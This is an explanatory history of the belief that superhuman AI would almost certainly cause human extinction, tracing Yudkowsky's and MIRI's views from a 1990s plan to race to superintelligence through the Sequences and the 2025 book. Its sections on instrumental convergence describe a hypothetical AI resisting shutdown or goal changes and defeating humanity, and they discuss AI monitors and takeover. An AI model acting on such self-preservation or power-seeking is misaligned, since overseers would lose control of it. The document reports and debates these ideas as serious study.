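# How the belief that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone developed, from Friendly AI to public campaigning

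## The claim that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone

Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) believe that superhuman AI built with methods like today's would almost certainly cause human extinction. This is the near-certain-doom position, and those who hold it are high pessimists. The best-known high pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher and writer born in 1979. He began his career wanting superhuman AI to arrive as soon as possible. His closest ally is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000.

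Yudkowsky and Soares put the position most bluntly in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean literally that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus's 2025 review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In *The Problem*, an August 2025 essay, MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Even critics such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, though they complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that it offers little evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares have not softened their position since. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked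 the book's first anniversary by giving away a thousand copies and asking for "all hands on deck."

Both statements are conditional. High pessimists do not think that current chatbots are about to kill anyone, nor that extinction is inevitable, since governments could ban the technology. Someone who expected such a ban could hold the position and still think extinction fairly unlikely overall.

The argument has three parts: people can build superhuman AI, it would by default have goals that nobody chose, and it would win a conflict with humanity. All three must hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each part 80%, assuming the parts before it hold, gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. To exceed 90%, they would have to give each part about 96.5% or more. MIRI defends that kind of confidence by arguing that many different paths lead to catastrophe and few avoid it. On this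 view, uncertainty about the future does not imply even odds, just as not knowing whether a lottery ticket will win does not give it a 50% chance.

### People can build superhuman AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI with a wide range of human-level mental abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term because people disagree so much about what it covers. They write instead about superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks.

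They see nothing in physics that would keep silicon minds below the human level forever, and note that some AI companies openly plan to build superintelligence and expect to profit from it. MIRI's essay adds that human ability is not a natural stopping point. The program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the board game Go and could outplay every human after three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The human birth canal limited how large brains could grow, but a company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

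High pessimists also expect AI to speed up its own development. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that designs machines better than people do could design a still better one, and so on. He called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Users of LessWrong, the web forum where much of this argument took place, call an abrupt intelligence explosion "foom".

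Few of the recent critics deny that superintelligence is possible. Kaveh (2026), a physicist who attacks extinction scenarios in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, says he always assumed it was. The sharper disagreement is about pace. *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, claims that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips any human at it. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, a reader who also worries about AI takeover listed chess, mathematics and coding as counterexamples. A defender of the essay conceded that the passage was hyperbolic, then asked whether a three-year period of roughly human-level AI would change the conclusion. One critic thought it would make a takeover about a third as likely, because superintelligence would then arrive in a world that already had roughly human-level systems.

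### Nobody would have chosen its goals

Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This claim is the standard reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is good and do it unprompted. Bostrom's best-known illustration, from a 2003 paper, is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence that could understand human ethics perfectly well but have no reason to act on it, because its only goal is to make paperclips.

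Orthogonality shows only that a superintelligence could have bad goals. To argue that it probably would, high pessimists point to how companies make AI systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as "grown, not crafted." Engineers set up billions of numbers, a language model's weights, and run an optimization algorithm that adjusts them over months as it processes trillions of words. They do not write the model's behavior line by line, and nobody can read the finished weights and work out what the system will do.

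MIRI's researchers divide the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means picking a goal that stays safe even when a very capable system carries it out fully. Inner alignment means getting any particular goal into the system, and they consider this the more basic problem because training shapes what an AI does but gives no direct control over what it aims at. They mainly compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, but people came to want sweet and fatty food. Those tastes tracked good nutrition until industry invented junk food. MIRI expects an AI to end up with similar stand-ins for whatever its trainers rewarded, and these to stop matching what was rewarded as the AI becomes more capable.

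Kraus thinks the comparison with evolution is weak, because AI developers can oversee the process, pause it, run tests and change course, which nobody did with evolution. He also thinks near-future AI systems might be capable enough to help with alignment research and still safe to use. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust.

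Another reason they discount testing is that people can safely study only an AI too weak to take over. A superintelligence could take over, and nobody can rehearse that situation without being in it. In the LessWrong comments, a defender of MIRI's essay compared this to raising a dragon in a city. What people learn from the harmless infant has to carry over, correctly and at the first attempt, to an adult that can burn the city down, whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade. A critic replied that two situations can differ and still be alike in the ways that matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too.

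The critic has a point, because the dragon example shows that some risk remains after any amount of testing, while near-certainty requires that the safety methods would probably fail. The defender tried to support that stronger claim with a hypothetical in which two dozen things change between the safe situation and the deadly one. Researchers notice twelve of them early and foresee six more, which leaves six they miss. But those numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured how many such surprises there would be or how many would be fatal.

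### It would win a conflict with humanity

High pessimists expect a machine with strange goals to come into conflict with people even if it has no interest in them. They base this on instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, and Bostrom later defended the idea under its present name.

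MIRI's example is an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill:

- If someone switches the AI off, the ball is less likely to reach the top, so the AI has a reason to prevent it.
- If someone gives the AI a different goal, the ball is again less likely to get there, so it has a reason to resist that too.
- More energy, materials and influence make success more likely, whatever the hill and whatever the ball.

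The argument requires an AI to have a "goal" only in the sense that the chess program Stockfish has one, which is that it keeps steering toward a win no matter what its opponent does. The AI doesn't need a survival instinct or any feelings.

MIRI describes several ways in which such aims could end in extinction. The AI might use up the air, water and sunlight that people live on. It might remove humans because they could build a rival superintelligence. Or it might build self-replicating machinery so quickly that waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months, even if it never regarded people as a threat. Some optimists answer with the economic law of comparative advantage, which says that even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law stops protecting the weaker party once the stronger one gains more by overpowering it,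 just as people did not go on trading with horses after they had cars.

To show who would win a conflict between superhuman AI and humanity, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than other humans. Each week they would do about two hundred years' worth of thinking. MIRI accepts that experiments take time and that new technology would not arrive ten thousand times faster, but it still expects the gap to resemble the one between a modern army and a medieval one.

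Kaveh attacks this step. He argues that moving the material for a machine civilization around the world would be slow, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated global attack without being detected. A better chess player can count on winning because chess has no such obstacles. Kraus adds that companies could tighten their security, that cheap AI models could watch powerful ones for signs of malice, and that billions of other capable AI agents might obstruct a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that humans would not know how to keep those other agents on their side. Much of the dispute over who would win is therefore about alignment again, since humanity's prospects depend heavily on whether it has trustworthy AI of its own.

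### How the position differs from wider concern about AI

Many researchers fear that AI could kill everyone but do not think it almost certain. People often compare their views by p(doom), the probability they give that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. A month before, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at greater than 10% for the coming decade and called current risks low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. The headline omits "greater than". Geoffrey Hinton,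 a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2024 that he thought the risk was more than 50%.

| Who | When | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | August 2025 | upward of 90% | Human extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | about 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI |
| Geoffrey Hinton | April 2024 | more than 50% | "The existential threat", with no time limit |
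| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | greater than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |

The figures are not all estimates of the same thing. MIRI's applies if governments do little, and Hubinger's covers only ten years, so a person could consistently agree with both. Hinton has also said that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. Yudkowsky has gone well above MIRI's 90%. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

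Some critics think nobody should state such numbers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, a response to Hubinger, objects that the public takes them for expert estimates, even though no one has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. That is a good reason not to read anything into the difference between 50% and 60%, but the numbers can still separate people who hold clearly different views. Irving says his 50% is not precise and reflects basic disputes that will probably stay open until it is too late to change course. High pessimists believe they can already tell how most of those disputes will be resolved. The two views can still lead to similar practical conclusions, and Irving also wants AI development to pause now.

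Some people are seriously concerned for other reasons. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, including easier access to dangerous technologies. On this view, an AI that did exactly what its users wanted could still lead to catastrophe, and some alignment research makes things worse by speeding up dangerous capabilities.

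### The people, the organizations and the dates

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They meant to build a seed AI, which would start below human level and improve its own design. They hoped it would become what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, a superintelligence that its designers had made reliably good for humanity. He started LessWrong in 2009. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew on Yudkowsky's work and brought the subject to a much larger audience.

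| Period | Episode |
|---|---|
| 1996–2002 | Yudkowsky calls for superintelligence as soon as possible, co-founds the Singularity Institute, publishes *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and gives up the plan to race |
| 2006–2009 | He writes hundreds of essays on reasoning and AI, and debates the intelligence explosion with the economist Robin Hanson |
| 2010–2020 | The institute becomes MIRI (2013) and works on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoning agent would work |
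| April 2022 | Yudkowsky publishes the "Death with Dignity" post, and readers argue over it |
| From late 2022 | ChatGPT brings large language models to the public, and high pessimists have to fit them into their account |
| 2023 | Yudkowsky calls in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and open letters on AI risk appear |
| 2024–2025 | MIRI announces its turn to policy and public communication, and the book comes out in September 2025 |
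| 2026 | Campaigners press the public and legislators for a ban on superintelligence |

Much of what people know about the early years comes from Yudkowsky's recollections, written after he had rejected his first plan, but these can be checked against documents of the time. The institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of AI safety*, whereas later accounts often describe its original purpose as accelerating AI. The institute was therefore using the word "Friendly" early, but American nonprofits file these forms after the tax year ends, so even the first cannot show what the founders intended in July 2000.

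## The plan to race to superintelligence and its abandonment, 1996–2002

Tax forms are weak evidence of what the institute's founders wanted, but Yudkowsky had been publishing his own aims for years by then. Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page called "Staring into the Singularity" in *Sites*, a message to a mailing list on November 18, 1996, when he was 17. He took the word "Singularity" from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who used it for the point when technology creates minds smarter than humans and nobody can predict what comes next. Yudkowsky told the list that his page included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

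In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that this started when he read one sentence about the Singularity in a library book by Vinge. He said he decided that Vinge was right and knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

### A seed AI by 2010

He made his plan public on January 1, 2000. In the announcement, headed *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave 2010 as the target date, assuming that work began soon. In an April 2001 revision of the plan itself, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he called 2005 preferable. He did not mean either date as a forecast. They were deadlines, and he admitted that AI might well take longer. The plan ran roughly as follows:

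1. Volunteers write a free, open-source AI framework, as other volunteers had written the operating system Linux.
2. Companies adopt the framework as a programmer's assistant that finds bugs and makes software cheaper, and an industry grows up around it.
3. Researchers use the industry's money and improvements to build a seed AI.
4. The seed AI runs on rented supercomputers and redesigns itself until it is smarter than people and "can decide what to do next."

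Yudkowsky guessed that the work could start with about $100,000, as long as $300,000 was available to keep it going for three years. The first team would be two programmers, including him. His main evidence that a program could improve its own methods was Eurisko, a program built by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from game-playing to circuit design.

In 2000 he expected opposition and planned to get around it. He wrote that supporters should fight attempts to regulate AI, or "evade those regulations if they are successful." He suggested keeping copies of the work in several countries so that the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a government banned AI outright, the programmers could continue anonymously using encryption. He thought a complete ban was unlikely in the United States, but he worried enough about public hostility to drop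 an earlier idea of running the final AI across the internet, where it would have been an easy target. In 2023 he asked governments for the kind of restriction he had planned to evade.

The plan also called for a nonprofit to collect donations and pay the programmers. Yudkowsky was reluctant to found it because he thought his job was to write the AI, and he asked readers to suggest someone with more charisma and organizing talent. Brian Atkins funded the Singularity Institute, and once it existed, Yudkowsky set most of the plan aside. A private team would design the seed AI. The Institute would not try to start an industry, and it did not expect to work in the open.

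### Nanotechnology as the reason to hurry

Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build superintelligence because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world first. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularized the idea of nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. Many people who took it seriously feared "grey goo", self-copying machines that run out of control and consume the planet, but Yudkowsky was more afraid that people would deliberately use nanotechnology as a weapon.

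Yudkowsky gave his reasons in a January 1999 message headed *Re: Major Technologies*. Nuclear deterrence had worked partly because each side could see the other's arsenal and neither could win by striking first. Nanoweapons would be more destructive, a country could develop them with less warning, and whoever struck first would have a bigger advantage. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to building nanoweapons might therefore attack before the rival had them. Billy Brown, another list member, pointed out that the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had thought a good deal about defenses. Yudkowsky replied that these defenses might stop malfunctioning machines but would always lose to military ones.

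By March 2000, Yudkowsky had given up on preventing a nanotechnological war. He wished a correspondent luck in trying to stop one, but called the task hopeless in the long run (Yudkowsky, 2000). He wrote that the useful thing to do was to delay the war until a couple of years after the first nanocomputers, and to get those computers to a few AI researchers, including him.

Yudkowsky set the 2010 target by estimating when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened. He put nanotechnology at about 2010 or earlier, AI at about 2020, and uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, at about 2040. He thought a determined effort could close the ten-year gap between nanotechnology and AI, but not the longer gap for uploading, which would also be harder to speed up. He concluded that nobody could "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get."

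### The premise that carried the conclusion

Racing to superintelligence made sense only if superintelligence would be better than the disaster it was meant to prevent. Yudkowsky had told a list member called den Otter that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, but that "the difference is that an AI can have a conscience." Den Otter objected that a superintelligence would be far more formidable than nanotechnology, because it could keep inventing new ways through any defense. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in August, in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, that the extra power hardly mattered, since people would be just as dead either way.

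Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to have a conscience because he thought that if anything was truly right, such a mind would discover it and do it. He thought the problem was probably too hard for people, who had argued about morality for thousands of years without settling it. He also accepted that there might be nothing to discover. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave "moderate probability" to the possibility that life is meaningless, but set it aside because it "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations."

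The cancelling step is simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning a superintelligence could discover, and let G be what the world gains in that case if someone builds one. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so building and not building come out equal:

expected gain from building = p × G + (1 − p) × 0 = p × G

This is positive for any p above zero, so someone who thought life was 99% likely to be meaningless should still build the superintelligence.

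The calculation leaves out the possibility that something can matter a great deal to people even if no argument would make every possible mind care about it. Dan Fabulich raised this on the list in March 1999, objecting in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" were not the only options, because his own goals were real goals even if they had value only to him. Suppose this third case has probability q, and that in it a superintelligence with no reason to care about people would cause them a loss of L. The expected gain becomes p × G − q × L, which can be negative, so deciding whether to build a superintelligence requires estimating q and L.

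Yudkowsky later found the same fault himself. He described it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), part of a series of autobiographical essays that he began publishing in September 2008 and collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. He wrote that he had assumed, without noticing, that an argument that could move any mind was the same thing as what people mean by "right." He added that the cancelling trick would work just as well if everything were equally meaningful, with every outcome worth 100.

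Yudkowsky's plan therefore depended more on the moral premise than on the nanotechnology forecast. The forecast gave him a reason to hurry, but he would have had a reason to build superintelligence even if he had not believed it. Without the moral premise, winning the race would only have replaced one technology likely to kill people with another.

In September 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this "precludes taking us apart for spare atoms." He thought they might need the atoms and might be right to use them. He wrote that he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, his loved ones and the whole human race, and asked whether it was so horrible for humanity to die "giving birth to something greater." He said his commitment would hardly change if the probabilities of such outcomes were anywhere from 0% to 90%. In *Frequently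 Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, a 1999 essay that he updated in 2000, he wrote that humanity's role was to "become or create our successors." He still hoped for a better outcome, and in September 1999, in *Dreams of Transcendence* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he looked forward to "endless growth for every human being."

Yudkowsky's trust that a superintelligence would act morally also changed how he saw an intelligence explosion. In *Singularity Analysis* he argued that a seed AI's intelligence would rise sharply once each gain produced another at least as large. The philosopher Max More doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to anything drastically superhuman. Yudkowsky conceded that More might be right and that an AI short of computing power could get stuck near the human level, but thought it could stay there for ten years at most. A year later he told den Otter that, with luck,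 the AI would never be both dangerous and controllable for long enough for anyone to misuse it. He saw an uncontrollable superintelligence partly as a safeguard against people. High pessimists still expect superintelligence to escape human control but no longer trust it to do what is right.

### From a small doubt to a full stop

In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky traced his change of mind to a thought he had in 2000, that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. His first answer was that in a meaningless world nothing would be right, including respecting their wishes. But those people would then have a reason to oppose his project and support one that promised to spare them. This contradicted an argument he had been proud of, that nobody on Earth had a legitimate reason to fight over the Singularity.

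He also thought of Atkins, who was funding the Institute and presumably did not want to die. Yudkowsky did not want someone to fund a project out of altruism without knowing what it might do to him. So he started working out how a programmer could give an AI a fallback morality, in case it could not discover one. He still believed the original argument and regarded this as a fix for a minor flaw. In 2008 he thought his motives had mattered much less than the work itself, which was his first attempt to figure out how to give a machine moral goals.

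The result was Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky laid out in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he still saw it at the time as a "contingency plan" for the unlikely event that life was meaningless. The fallback made it easier to doubt his first theory, because he could admit a 10% chance of being wrong, then 20%, without giving up on the Singularity. But the gradual retreat also let him keep the rest of his strategy. He went on repeating the usual arguments against banning or regulating technology and still wanted to start programming as soon as the Institute had enough money.

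In 2002 Yudkowsky began to see intelligence as an optimization process, which is anything that steers the future into a narrow set of outcomes. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he wrote that the idea came from three examples. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which produces complicated designs without foresight. Then, for an unfinished science fiction story, he imagined a physical effect that forced a certain outcome to happen, along with whatever had to come first. An optimization process needs no wisdom and will steer toward whatever its design happens to favor, so a very intelligent machine might fill the universe with paperclips.

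He then looked back at the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that, as far as the design made sense at all, it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. The AI was supposed to prepare for a goal it had not yet discovered, and if no such goal existed, it would have kept preparing. It would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. In *Singularity Analysis* he had instead expected that an AI that became certain all goals were worthless would simply become inactive, and he had written "Who cares?" beside that outcome.

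*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates Yudkowsky's full break with the plan to late 2002. He wrote that he had known people could die and that nanotechnology might kill everyone, but had never really felt that his own project could fail and kill everyone too. He now saw that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however careful his reasons for going ahead had been. He compared his old position to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine because he had a good argument for hurrying. He decided to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI, although he would lose status among AI researchers, who respected people with code to show.

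This standard was much stricter than his earlier one. In 2000 he had wanted to take almost any route to superintelligence, because delay seemed deadly. After 2002 he thought that nobody should build one without positive knowledge that it was safe, and that only a very small fraction of possible designs would happen to be safe. That belief is an early version of the near-certain-doom position. Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, pointed out a drawback in the comments on the essay. Making an AI friendly would probably take longer than making the first powerful AI, he wrote, so a team that solved friendliness first was unlikely to win. He also suspected that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

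Yudkowsky announced the race plan on January 1, 2000, and was still asking for nanocomputers that March, so accounts that place this change in the late 1990s are too early. The end of the plan is harder to date. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the final break to 2003, while the essay dates it to late 2002. Yudkowsky was writing by September 18, 2002, in *Rationality, intelligence, evolution* (2002), about what intelligence and evolution have in common. That fits a break later that year, but he may not yet have drawn his conclusion. He has said he is unsure of the order of the important events and the years in which they happened.

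### How well his memory matches the earlier documents

Yudkowsky wrote the 2008 essays from memory. He said in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he could not stand to read his old work, and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. He remembered the central argument well, since the step in which meaninglessness cancels out appears in the 1998 text.

Yudkowsky later understated how much danger he had seen. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he described his younger self as believing that any movement toward superintelligence was "a pure good without a hint of danger." But in 1998 he had openly accepted that superintelligence might kill everyone, and in 1999 he had told den Otter that he worried about "AI abuse" and perhaps did not worry enough. He had missed the possibility that a superintelligence could kill everyone without achieving anything worthwhile.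 His account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* was more accurate. There he recalled thinking that "the Future was indestructible", a belief compatible with the death of every human being.

He also made dropping his open-source project look more like a response to danger than it was. In the same account of 2001, he wrote that he "did at least give up" on the project after admitting AI could be dangerous. But in the April 2001 version of the plan, he explained that a better understanding of seed AI suggested a small team could build one with fewer resources, and that the open-source plan would still be "a valid fallback" if this proved wrong. He apparently had not yet ruled out giving the technology to everyone.

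The five essays that follow Yudkowsky from the 1997 argument to the 2002 break also omit the proposals to hide from regulators. They do not mention Fabulich either, although he had pointed to much the same gap a year before Yudkowsky's own doubt. These omissions make the change look more like a private struggle than it was, because at least two people on a public mailing list had told Yudkowsky what was wrong with the plan before he published it.

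The largest omission is the nanotechnology forecast. The essays mention nanoweapons as one of Yudkowsky's reasons for haste, but he does not reconsider whether he was right to expect them so soon. In the plan, he had given a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 at the current rate of progress, and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2012, a date he then moved up to 2010 or earlier. In 2008 most of that period was still to come, so he could not yet have called the forecast a failure, although his preferred deadline of 2005 had passed uneventfully. By the end of 2020 nobody had built Drexler's machines or fought a war with them.

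Racing to superintelligence would therefore have been a mistake even if Yudkowsky had been right about machine morality, because the nanotechnological war it was meant to preempt did not happen. In the essays he examines his moral error at length and concludes that people should not act on a best guess about something they do not understand. He does not examine as closely his confidence that he knew when a technology would arrive and that it would end the world. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel cited these early forecasts as a reason not to defer to Yudkowsky about AI.

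## The essays of 2006–2009 and the debate with Robin Hanson

By the end of 2002 Yudkowsky believed that very few possible superintelligences would be safe. He explained why in hundreds of essays. He wrote most of them between 2006 and 2009 for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 he moved them to LessWrong, whose users call them the Sequences. Most of the essays are about how to reason better and barely mention AI, but four of their claims became premises of the argument that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

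### No argument would persuade every possible mind

As a teenager, Yudkowsky had trusted a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover what was right and do it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he argued that no argument could convince every possible mind. A trillion bits of information could specify up to 2 to the power of a trillion minds, and if any one of them rejected a moral argument, the claim that they would all accept it would be false.

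Yudkowsky illustrated this with a mind in which a certain transistor puts out +3 volts at the moment the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor. At that moment, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so this mind rejects the argument. Yudkowsky concluded that whether an argument persuades depends on the mind that processes it. He also argued that an AI has no separate, reasonable self that could read its code and refuse to follow it. He listed his earlier self, "Eliezer1996", among the people who had hoped that an AI would become virtuous by itself.

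Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, can accept that the grey man could exist but call him irrational, and say that rational minds would agree about morality as they would about arithmetic. But Yudkowsky argued that even consistent reasoners need starting assumptions. Two reasoners who see four red balls and one white ball drawn from a barrel can apply the same rule of probability and still disagree about the chance that the next ball is red. One can put it at 5/7 and the other at 2/7, because they began with different beliefs about the barrel. A realist can still reply that one of those beliefs was unreasonable.

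A more practical weakness of the counting argument is that engineers do not pick minds at random. A reader called stcredzero raised this on LessWrong, under a repost of a companion essay (MinibearRex, 2012, *The Design Space of Minds in General*), asking how much of the space of possible AIs people could reach in the near future. A company that trains an AI on human writing and tests it before release is searching a small and unusual part of that space. Like the orthogonality thesis, the counting argument shows that a bad AI is possible but not how likely one is.

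### Evolution made creatures that want other things

MIRI's comparison between training and evolution draws on an argument from *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), in which Yudkowsky asked why evolution had not made creatures that cared only about spreading their genes. Such creatures would have no interest in sex with birth control and would turn down candy whenever it hurt their chances of reproducing.

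He answered that animals learned from rewards long before they could plan very far ahead. No early animal could work out that eating sugary food in the fall would store fat for the winter and help it have offspring the following summer. Evolution made apples taste good, so the animal only had to find more apples. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what already felt rewarding. Nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the 20th century. Evolution had selected only for that fitness, but it gave humans many separate desires, which he called "a thousand shards of desire."

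In 2007 Yudkowsky was mainly explaining why human values are so complicated. He wrote that a human engineer, unlike evolution, could have programmed the goal of spreading genes directly and avoided "the obvious failure mode where it invents condoms." The comparison with evolution became more worrying for AI once developers relied on training, because they were then shaping behavior through rewards, much as evolution had, instead of programming goals directly.

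Critics can answer that evolution did not fail so badly, since most people still want children and there are more than eight billion humans. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asked whether readers would agree to die now if something then used their atoms to spread their genes as efficiently as possible. Hardly anyone would, so people do not value genetic fitness for its own sake. This doesn't answer Kraus's point that AI developers, unlike evolution, can intervene along the way.

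### A wish leaves out most of what people mean

Developers who could give a machine any goal would still have to specify it. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined an "Outcome Pump", a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen result happens. Its owner uses a wheelchair and cannot rescue their mother from a burning building. The pump cannot process English, so the owner identifies her with a photograph and sets it to favor futures in which she is farther from the center of the building. The pump produces a future in which the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

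If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Each new rule still allows other bad outcomes, because the owner wants her alive, unhurt and not traumatized, not just far away. The owner might also accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a stranger. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

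How badly the wish goes wrong depends on how hard the pump pushes. Since it keeps resetting until it accepts a future, the final probability of each outcome is proportional to:

(its original probability) × (1 − its reset probability)

Suppose a rescue by firefighters was originally 10,000 times as likely as an explosion that threw her clear. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the pump is more than 10,000 times as likely to accept it as to accept the rescue. A pump that only mildly favored distance would usually bring the firefighters. The story is therefore more a warning about extreme optimization, which high pessimists expect from a superintelligence, than about every imprecise request.

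Critics cited the essay as evidence that Yudkowsky had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values, a dispute that language models had made urgent. In May 2024 he added a note saying that the essay was about how much information an AI's goals would have to contain, and that he had never doubted a superintelligence could understand people.

### Losing one value could ruin the future

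In January 2009, Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that an AI could ruin everything even if it got most of human morality right and missed only a small part. He wrote that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. He said this statement relied on more of his earlier essays than any other he had made.

His best-known example is boredom. An AI that shared every human value except the desire not to do the same thing over and over could find the most worthwhile moment possible and then fill the universe with copies of it. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness as qualities so important that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value.

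One objection is that exploring helps with almost any goal, so an AI might keep seeking new experiences even if nobody had taught it to dislike repetition. Yudkowsky thought an efficient explorer would search for a while, settle on the best option and repeat it forever. Hanson told him in the comments that he had read all the essays and still disagreed with their grand conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values. Yudkowsky replied that people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them, so they naturally think it turned out well.

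Because he thought value was so complicated, Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection, rather than have programmers write in their own list of good things. He had called this proposal "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004. Hanson objected that many people would still see an attempt to put such an AI in charge of the world as an act of war against them.

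The fragility of value is most dangerous if one AI controls the whole future. If many people and AIs with different goals shared power, an AI that lacked boredom would waste only its own share, as long as the others could defend theirs. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued in November and December 2008 about whether a single AI could gain that much control.

### How large a jump Yudkowsky expected

Yudkowsky had already made his case to an academic audience that year in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky warned that people tend to imagine AI as a kind of person, and he described two ways a project could fail. Its programmers might successfully build something they should not have wanted, or they might build something that did not do what they intended.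 To illustrate the second, he told a famous story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks but that instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He noted that the story might be apocryphal.

In the chapter he assumed that an AI's intelligence could jump by an arbitrarily large amount. He gave three reasons: the assumption was cautious, it discouraged people from building AI they did not understand, and he thought large jumps were likely. Only the third is a claim about what will happen. The first two are good reasons to prepare for a large jump, but not to be nearly certain that one will occur.

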